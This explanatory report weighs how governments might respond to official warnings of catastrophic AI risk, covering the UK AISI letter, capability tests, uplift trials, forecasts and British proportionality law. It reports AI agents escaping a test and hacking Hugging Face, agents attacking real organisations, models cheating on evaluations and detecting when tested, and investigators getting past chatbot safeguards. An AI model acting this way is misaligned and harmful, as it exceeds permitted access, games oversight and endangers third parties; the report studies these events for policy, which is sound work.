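# How governments can respond in proportion to official warnings of catastrophic AI risk

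## What is an official warning of catastrophic AI risk, and what does it ask a government to decide?

An official warning of catastrophic AI risk is an assessment, by a public body whose job includes advising government, that artificial intelligence could cause severe harm. The body may send it to ministers or publish it. Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on a very large scale. Legislators who needed a number have set the threshold at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars of damage, from one incident. The experts behind the broadest warnings think the harm could be very large but admit that they do not know whether it will happen. Ministers still have to choose a response, ranging from watching more closely to taking the power to stop a model, and justify its cost to people who may never see the harm it prevented.

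### The letter of 29 November 2026

The British government received a pointed warning from one of its own research bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was founded in 2023 to test advanced AI models and has no regulatory powers. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, set out their concerns in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026. The next day Burnham quoted from the letter to the Liaison Committee, a committee of MPs that questions the prime minister, and asked AISI to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

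The directors' central judgement is that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that if things continue as they are, AI systems could gain abilities faster than people gain the means to oversee and control them. They added that this could have "potentially significant consequences for harm". Burnham read out their words, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

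The directors' reasoning starts from AI developers' use of their current models to help build the next ones. The end point of that trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". Inc. Russia (2026), a business magazine that summarised the letter at length, gives the figures they relied on. Claude models at the American developer Anthropic did the main part of the work in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic has not yet recorded a case in which AI developed a new model fully autonomously.

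The directors' worry applies even if AI systems are not fully autonomous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than the staff can check, the company has to hand some of the checking to other AI systems. Any mistake those systems miss can pass into the next generation of models, which will do more of the work. People could lose track of what they are building by delegating work in steps that each seem sensible.

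The directors wrote that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also told Burnham that no known method fully ensures that a model will always act as its developer intends, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a digest of a German news report. Inc. Russia's summary describes companies using their strongest models inside their own laboratories for months before release, and some of those models may never reach the market. Officials who test only what is on sale would then be testing older models than the ones companies are using.

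The directors also listed reasons why they might be wrong. Progress could slow because of a shortage of computing power or new training data, or because current models cannot interpret ambiguous experimental results without help. Much of their data came from developers' internal assessments. The only action Inc. Russia attributes to the directors is AISI's plan to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks. The standards would cover monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

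Burnham repeated the hedge to MPs but went further than the directors when he said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". That phrase implies that there is a threshold and that the world is moving towards it, while the directors' central sentence claims neither. This is a small example of how a warning becomes stronger as it passes from scientists to the public, and a reason to check the original wording when judging what response the warning can support.

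### Other official warnings

An earlier warning came on 1 July 2026, when the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 40 experts from different regions, published a preliminary report for governments in general. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether by itself or in the hands of malicious users. The panel also identified a problem that affects the whole subject, which is that policymakers need robust evidence to regulate AI well, but the evidence is struggling to keep up with the technology. The panel's task was to assess the science, and it can inform governments but cannot bind them. In Reuters' account,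 the call to act came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who said that "the cost of waiting is rising".

Two British bodies issued narrower warnings in November. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, said Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical national infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, the Cyprus Mail reported. Later that month, the Bank of England, which has a legal duty to protect financial stability, flagged risks from the most advanced AI models. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation in testing new models.

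These two warnings are more definite than the AISI letter, which matters for policy. The NCSC named a target, a period and a likely attacker, and its advice to prepare follows directly. Accepting that advice doesn't require any belief about AI building AI, so a prime minister who thought recursive self-improvement was a fantasy would still have to deal with the warning. The AISI directors and the UN panel described something much less definite that could also be much worse, and it is harder to say how a government would prepare for it.

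The issuing bodies also differ in their relationship to those they warn. AISI's website lists it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while its page on the government website, in a copy from June 2026, lists it in the Cabinet Office. Either way, it is part of the government it advises, and the public read the November letter because a prime minister wanted them to. The UN panel published for every government at once. This difference doesn't affect whether a finding is true, but Parliament and the public have less information when ministers can choose to keep a warning private.

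An official warning is also different from a personal estimate of the risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported his remark alongside Burnham's answers in the Commons. Hubinger knows the field from the inside, and his figure is more precise than the directors' "highly uncertain", but it is one person's belief. When AISI's directors write to a prime minister, the institute's testing record backs their warning, and MPs can ask ministers to account for their response.

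### The harms in view

All of these bodies are mainly concerned with frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reproduces the British government's 2023 definition, which covers highly capable models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because this standard rises as models improve, a model that counted as frontier in 2023 would be unremarkable now, even though its abilities have not changed.

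One harm of concern is biological and chemical misuse. A person who wants to make a dangerous virus or a toxic agent usually lacks the know-how, and an AI model could supply part of it by explaining the steps and troubleshooting failures. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that in AISI's tests, non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This is some evidence for the concern, although a person with a feasible plan would still have more work to do to produce a weapon.

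Cyberattacks follow a similar logic, but their harm has already begun. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to company bosses in April 2026, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that the worst attacks had for years depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals. New models are becoming able to do work that used to need that skill, they wrote, such as finding weaknesses in software. When attacks no longer depend on rare skill, more people can carry them out, and each person can attack more often. Burnham told MPs that AI tools had helped whoever attacked the Department for Work and Pensions a few days earlier.

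Both kinds of misuse are harder to contain with an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. When a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model, run it privately and try to strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model it runs on its own servers can restrict access the same day. Precautions for an open-weight model have to come before release, which is why much of the argument about controls is about timing.

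Loss of control is a different sort of harm because it does not require anyone to act maliciously. It occurs when an AI system acts outside human oversight in a way that people cannot readily stop. Researchers at the House of Lords Library note that experts have identified theoretical routes to it, and that its likelihood and impact are both uncertain. The AISI directors describe one such route, delegated checking, which involves no dramatic escape.

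Recursive self-improvement bears on all of these harms because it would shorten the time available to deal with them. Human researchers are scarce, but if AI systems could do the work of the best of them, a company could run thousands or millions of copies in parallel, and each generation could help design the next. Nobody knows how much faster progress would then be, and estimates vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) reports estimates from interviews with AI researchers that range from two to twenty times the present pace. It also reports that Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research has suggested that a thousand-fold leap in capabilities within one year is possible. Even a doubling of the present pace would make it harder for a legislature that takes two years to pass a bill to keep up.

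A tail risk is an outcome that experts judge unlikely but so harmful that it can dominate a decision. British ministers have used the idea since AISI's beginnings. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in October 2023 that humanity might lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", that some experts thought it would never happen, and that people need not lose sleep over it. Sunak was talking about the complete loss of human control, while the AISI directors' 2026 letter was about AI capabilities advancing faster than oversight, which could end in a catastrophe or in something far milder. Comparing the two statements therefore doesn't quite show that the official estimate of the risk has shot up. The clear change is that AISI's directors now connect their concern to trends they can measure.

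### Five levels of response

A government that takes a warning seriously can respond at five levels, listed here roughly in order of how far they intrude on developers.

1. Monitoring: officials test models and gather information to follow what AI can do, without obliging developers to change anything.
2. Preparedness: the government strengthens cyber defences, health services and emergency plans so that an attack or accident does less damage.
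3. Disclosure duties: the law obliges developers to tell the government or the public about their models, their safety practices and their incidents.
4. Independent verification: outside experts get enough access to check whether developers' reports are true and their safeguards work.
5. Approval and stop powers: developers need permission before training or releasing certain models, or a public body can order them to halt.

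A government can work at several levels at once, but the higher levels depend on the lower ones. For example, a regulator has little use for the power to halt a model if it cannot tell which model to halt. The four "guardrails" that Burnham proposed for international agreement include openness from developers and checks by independent experts, which are the third and fourth levels. They also include the ability to "step in" when AI goes wrong, but do not specify who would hold that power. The Frontier Act, a July 2026 bill from US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would explicitly let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

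### What a warning leaves open

Choosing among those levels involves the scientific question of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It also involves the political question of how much of that risk a society should accept, what it should give up to reduce it, and who should bear the burden. British governments have tried to keep AISI on the scientific side. Technology secretary Peter Kyle said in February 2025 that its staff "are not politicians – nor should they be" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Later that year, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AISI's first survey of AI trends was not meant to make policy recommendations.

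The division is sound, but AISI's planned standards will make it harder to maintain. Anyone who writes a standard for managing risk must either set a tolerable level of risk or leave that decision to the companies, and both are political choices.

People who agree on the science can still disagree about the response. Sunak accepted in 2023 that the worst outcomes would be "incredibly serious", but he refused to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood. Burnham sees much the same lack of understanding as a reason for guardrails. President Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority and has dismissed international guardrails, the Associated Press reported in a story carried by WSOC-TV (2026). The two governments may disagree partly because they read the evidence differently, but a president who fears losing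 to China more than losing control of AI could accept everything in the AISI letter and still decline to slow down.

Developers now decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable in their products, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter. A government that puts off the decision therefore accepts the companies' judgment for the time being. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A parliamentary committee then asked ministers, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether they were considering statutory requirements.

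A warning such as the AISI letter gives only a partial answer even to the scientific question. Its central sentence contains no probability. "Could" could mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in three, and a sensible minister might treat those very differently. "Potentially significant consequences for harm" is just as vague.

The remark that there is no reliable evidence that safety techniques will be adequate describes only what has been shown so far, so it would be true even if the techniques turned out to work perfectly well. Laboratory tests cannot settle whether this lack of proof should count against the developers, as it would against the maker of a new medicine, or against those who want to restrict them. That depends partly on where a society places the burden of proof.

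A government also has to judge how well a remedy would work. An expert can be right about a danger without knowing whether a disclosure law would halve it or leave it unchanged. That is a separate factual question, and the people best placed to test models are not necessarily the best placed to answer it.

AISI's researchers found that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete by themselves was doubling within months. In May 2026, they said their evidence could not establish how that pace would change, when AI would reach particular thresholds, or how well these abilities would work against the defended systems of real companies (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). A minister would need to know all three before quantifying the risk.

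## How strong is the evidence behind the warnings?

Officials who warn about AI draw on tests of what models can do, incidents, trials of how much models help people, and forecasts. The tests and incidents became much more worrying during 2026. The most careful laboratory trial found little effect, but it used older models. Forecasters disagree about the worst outcomes by a factor of eight or more. Nobody can combine this evidence into a measured probability of catastrophe, but it supports some narrower conclusions.

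### Tests of what models can do

AISI measures cyber skill with a suite of self-contained tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

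In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Growth from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day would take a little over three years at the slower rate and just under two at the faster one. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

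The direction of this trend is better established than its speed. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, and AISI got 4.2 months from results that METR, a research non-profit, had collected on a separate set of software tasks. But only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they can't show how much further its ability goes. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This keeps models comparable but understates what they could do with more. Some results could instead overstate ability. In July, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill the tests were meant to measure.

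Longer tests use cyber ranges, simulated company networks where a model has to complete many steps in sequence by itself. A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on an undefended network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. AISI had previously reported that an earlier version of the model failed to finish "Cooling Tower". A minister who asks what a named model can do may therefore get a different answer a month later.

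The most striking result came on 1 December 2026, two days after the date on the AISI directors' letter. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger defences and no planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

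Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence about this one network. If the model's true success rate there were below about 78%, it would succeed in all 12 attempts less than 5% of the time. The result is much weaker evidence about real companies, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an intrusion. Mathur also reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers had intended.

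Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the NCSC, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. Both can be true because many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy.

Another tester, Irregular, found a weakness in evasion that AISI's range could not have revealed, because Zero Energy had no security team to evade. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. The model also did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

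These tests also give some idea of how long a government has before such abilities spread. In mid-2026, AISI found that a leading open-weight model trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Haigh expected open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. That forecast is based on a short trend, but it is specific enough to plan around.

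There is less direct test evidence on loss of control. AISI has tested whether models have the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's account of AISI's first trends survey. AISI's researchers thought that models would probably fail to copy themselves in real conditions, partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computers. The researchers had no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously. The ability to copy itself would be only one part of a model escaping control, and a model could have that ability for years without using it.

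### The covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all products that anyone can buy. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario involving a bomb attack and two to an attack on the electricity grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators met some resistance from all four, but got past it every time and obtained usable information from each within 12 hours.

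GAO then checked the plans with experts and site visits and judged them largely viable, despite some mistakes. One map put roads in the wrong place, and one plan did not account for high walls that would have blocked the view of the target, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). The investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience, so the plans did not come entirely from the chatbots.

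The companies replied that their products had improved since the spring. An OpenAI spokesperson said GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI also ran the requests behind 325 responses again, this time on GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers, though nobody outside the company had verified this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

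The reply is fair, but it would also apply to almost any audit, because GAO took about seven months to go from testing to publication and companies update their models faster than that. By the end of 2025, AISI's staff, who had more time and expertise, had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, which is a better reason to think the finding still holds.

Anthropic raised a more damaging objection, that GAO had no comparison group working without AI, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO therefore could not measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the tool than without it. A determined investigator with a search engine might have produced the same plans in 12 hours, or might have needed 40. GAO agreed that it had run too few tests for statistical significance and considered measuring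 speed outside its task. The test is good evidence that safeguards on popular products could fail in 2026, but it can't show that the failures made an attack more likely.

### Incidents outside the simulations

The attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents doing serious damage that nobody had asked for. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

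There is little doubt about what happened, but people disagree about what it means. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them, which makes the attack look like an extreme form of cheating in an exam. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Those differences matter a great deal for judging whether AI systems seek power, but less for judging whether a developer can keep its agents inside a test, which OpenAI failed to do.

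AISI disclosed a similar failure. It ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, and agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but AISI had given them live internet access and had switched off an OpenAI model's cyber safeguards to measure its underlying ability. OpenAI counted 19 events, of which two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. The incident is therefore evidence about agents told to attack something, with fewer restraints than usual. It doesn't show how often an assistant doing office work would act this way. AISI ran its later Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

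AI's role in the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, by contrast, is still only suspected. Staff detected the intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November and took services offline, but benefit and pension payments continued. Two days later the department confirmed that somebody had deliberately tried to get into its systems, and said it had no evidence that personal details had been compromised, as Pylas reported in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (2026).

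Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools and that the government was treating the attack as AI-enabled, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026). Investigators had not established who was responsible, and ministers had not named a tool or a method. By the time of the Zero Energy result, Engadget was calling it "an AI-powered hack" without qualification. Burnham may well be right, but the speed of an attack is only indirect evidence of AI use, since criminals automated attacks long before they had language models.

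Burnham also said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but he gave no breakdown. Reports may have risen because there were more attacks or because more victims were looking for signs of AI, and the NCSC published guidance on these attacks that same month. The NCSC's description of the attacks is more informative than the count. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no ability that an ordinary criminal lacked, but the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

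Since July, there has been clear evidence from real incidents that AI agents can break out of a test and attack a real company. These incidents don't show how often this happens, because nobody publishes how many agents ran during the same period without doing so. Nobody has reported a death from the incidents, and they didn't test the further steps needed to get from a hacked website to a catastrophe.

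### Does AI help people do dangerous things?

Uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they come closest to answering the question a minister would ask about misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest such trial in biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

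The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of work. About four people (5.2%) did in the group with AI and about five (6.6%) in the group without, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

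Only nine of the trial's 153 participants finished, so it could have missed quite a large effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbots might therefore slightly hinder novices or more than double their chances of success. The trial does rule out the most alarming possibility, that the models of mid-2025 turned most beginners into competent virologists.

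It also shows why the nearly fivefold gain that AISI found in novices' written plans doesn't reliably predict success in the lab. Laboratory work depends on steady hands, clean technique and noticing when something has gone wrong, and a chatbot can't help much with those. AISI has reported stronger results for novices in its own wet-lab studies, where models were better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting, and these results are more worrying for governments. A minister should give the randomised trial more weight when judging what models could do in 2025, but be much less confident about what they can do now.

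Nobody has settled how much AI models would help a person carry out a cyberattack. AISI's Zero Energy test tested models only when they worked alone.

### Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Tests and trials can't settle how likely the worst outcomes are, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome specifically through humans losing control of AI, and their median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Although different people answered the two questions, the inconsistency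 suggests that the estimates were not carefully calculated.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, brought experts together with superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. It rewarded them for persuading one another with good arguments, but months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts of AI risk. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Their figures were 12% and 2.13% for a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

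FRI then ran a smaller study with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. FRI asked both groups to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point. Their disagreement was therefore about how the world works, including how quickly societies change and how hard it would be for any system to defeat all of humanity, rather than about the result of a particular test.

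The superforecasters' record is a reason to trust them, but they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by more than the experts did. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, since someone could underestimate that progress and still be right that humanity is hard to wipe out. FRI found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and views on long-term risk.

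Individual estimates vary even more. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He was describing a world without serious precautions, so his figure isn't directly comparable with FRI's. Newspapers that print such numbers side by side usually leave out the condition.

### Why there is no measured probability

Actuaries can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Their absence so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, four years without one would rule out only an annual chance above about 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Because the chance actually changes from year to year, those four years are even less informative.

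Another approach is to break the path to disaster into steps and multiply their probabilities. A misuse case might need someone who wants to attack, access to a capable model, a way past its safeguards, success in making a weapon, and a failure of the authorities to stop it. If informed estimates for each step range from 10% to 50%, the product could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100. For loss of control, people don't agree on which steps are necessary.

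Old test results can also be misleading because developers keep releasing new versions, adding safeguards and giving models better tools. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, warned that it had become more common for models to tell test settings from real use. In April 2026, AISI described an agent that worked out the institute's name from inside a closed test environment, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

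Testers also depend on the companies they test. AISI could rerun its ranges on the later version of Mythos Preview because it received access, and it needs developers' help to test a model with safeguards off. GAO avoided this dependence by working covertly, but it could then see only what a paying customer sees. The AISI directors' letter also relied on developers' own figures. Companies have reasons both to exaggerate their models' capabilities and to play down their dangers, so it isn't obvious which way to correct their figures.

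### The case for ignoring the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that no past event is similar enough to provide such an estimate, and that nobody has a well-tested theory of AI risk like the physics used to predict an asteroid's path. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they argue that expressing a judgement as a percentage makes it seem more precise than it is.

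They argue that a good forecasting record doesn't make the estimates reliable, because forecasters build their records on events that happen fairly often and resolve fairly soon. For rare events, even huge errors barely affect a forecaster's score. The common Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and what happened, so if a disaster doesn't occur, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and one of 0.1% scores 0.000001. The 1% forecast may be ten times too high, but the penalty would be too small to stand out from ordinary errors on other questions.

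Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine and dispute. "Experts feel that the chance is 3%" is a weak reason if the experts can't explain why it isn't 0.3%. This argument is strongest against coercive measures, such as a ban on releasing a model, and weaker against asking a company to report accidents.

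*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations need a long time to adapt to an invention even when it works. Hospitals and power companies adapt even more slowly because their mistakes can have serious consequences and regulators watch them. People would keep control of AI by familiar means such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and fail-safes. The paper treats catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show whether it is.

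Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A persuasive email is useful to both a marketer and a fraudster, so the best defences come after it is sent, from spam filters and alert recipients. Kevin Walsh of GAO concluded something similar after his team's test, saying that present technology could not determine the motive behind a question. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents. They worry that confining powerful AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

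The events of 2026 support parts of this view and cast doubt on others. The NCSC found that AI-assisted attackers used old weaknesses, which fits the view well because the remedy is routine patching and backups. But slow adoption protects people only where the adopters are cautious. Criminals do not wait for a regulator or retrain a workforce, and the rise in reported attacks since September suggests, subject to the doubts already given, that they have adopted AI agents within months. The Hugging Face attack could count for or against the view, because the ordinary controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have stopped it, but one of the world's leading AI companies had failed to apply them well enough.

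Their critics reply that a government can't avoid the problem by declining to estimate the risk. Leaving developers to set the level of risk is sensible only if the risk is small or the available remedies are poor, so anyone who defends that policy is relying on a rough estimate of the odds, as is a minister who demands a licence for every large model.

This reply seems right, but it shows less than people who use it sometimes think. It gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 3% to one of 0.3%. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not recommend doing nothing. They favour resilience because it is worth having under very different estimates of the risk. The remaining dispute is over expensive or coercive measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is fairly large. Whether to adopt them depends on how a government should decide when it has no agreed probability.

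### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and his colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, on limited evidence, they may impose measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective and are hard to remove. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may act too late to prevent the harm.

Developers have already faced a version of this problem in biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues later reported a null result, so the companies may have been too cautious about those particular models. But the trial did not rule out a real effect, and the safeguards were in place for the stronger models that followed. AISI made the opposite error with its Zero Energy range,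 which it expected no model released in 2026 to beat. A government that had timed its cyber defences by that expectation would now be late.

Waiting also provides less certainty than it would if the technology changed more slowly. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published it the following February. Over those eight months, at AISI's estimated pace, the length of cyber task that a leading model could complete would have more than tripled. AI's biological capabilities may improve at a different rate, but developers had already replaced the models in the trial by the time it was published.

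## What does "proportionate" mean in law and in risk regulation?

A British minister who restricts an AI company may have to persuade a judge that the restriction is proportionate. The minister will need to explain how the restriction would help and why a milder one would not be enough, but won't be asked for a measured probability of catastrophe, which nobody has. European regulators, British safety inspectors and American agencies apply other standards, so they can reach different conclusions about the same measure on the same evidence.

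### The four questions in British law

The leading British case is about a bank. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered the whole UK financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The bank went to court, and the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013) gave what has become the standard wording of the test. Lord Sumption, who wrote the lead judgment, set out four questions:

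1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure?
4. Given the answers so far and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

In Lord Reed's fuller version, which courts also quote, a milder alternative counts only if it would not unacceptably compromise the aim. Without that qualification, governments would lose most cases, because a judge can nearly always think of a slightly milder measure that would work slightly less well. On the fourth question, he weighed the harm to the person affected against the importance of the aim, but counted that importance only to the extent that the measure would help achieve the aim. A minister therefore can't rely on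 the full severity of an AI catastrophe to defend an order that would barely reduce its likelihood.

Bank Mellat won by five votes to four. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the majority objected that the Treasury had singled out one bank when comparable banks posed the same risk. In court, the Treasury also relied on a justification that ministers had not given to Parliament and that was partly inconsistent with what they had said there. The dissenters, including Lord Reed, thought the Treasury had good reasons for leaving other Iranian banks out. Nine judges applied the same test to the same facts and split almost evenly, so nobody should treat the four questions as a formula.

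### When judges apply the test

Judges ask the four questions when a public body interferes with a qualified right under the European Convention on Human Rights. People can enforce Convention rights in British courts under the Human Rights Act 1998. Companies have some of these rights too, including a right to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions, which can include goodwill (the value of a firm's reputation and established customers). In the first judgment in the Bank Mellat case, published by The National Archives, the judge found that the order significantly affected the bank partly because the bank could no longer profit from its goodwill.

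The Treasury's barrister had argued that the damage to the bank's possessions was smaller than the damage to its business as a whole, and the judge accepted that this might be right in principle. The distinction could be important for AI companies because income that a company only hopes to earn is not usually a possession. A developer could therefore use this right more easily to challenge an order withdrawing a model with paying customers than to challenge a refusal to let it launch a new one.

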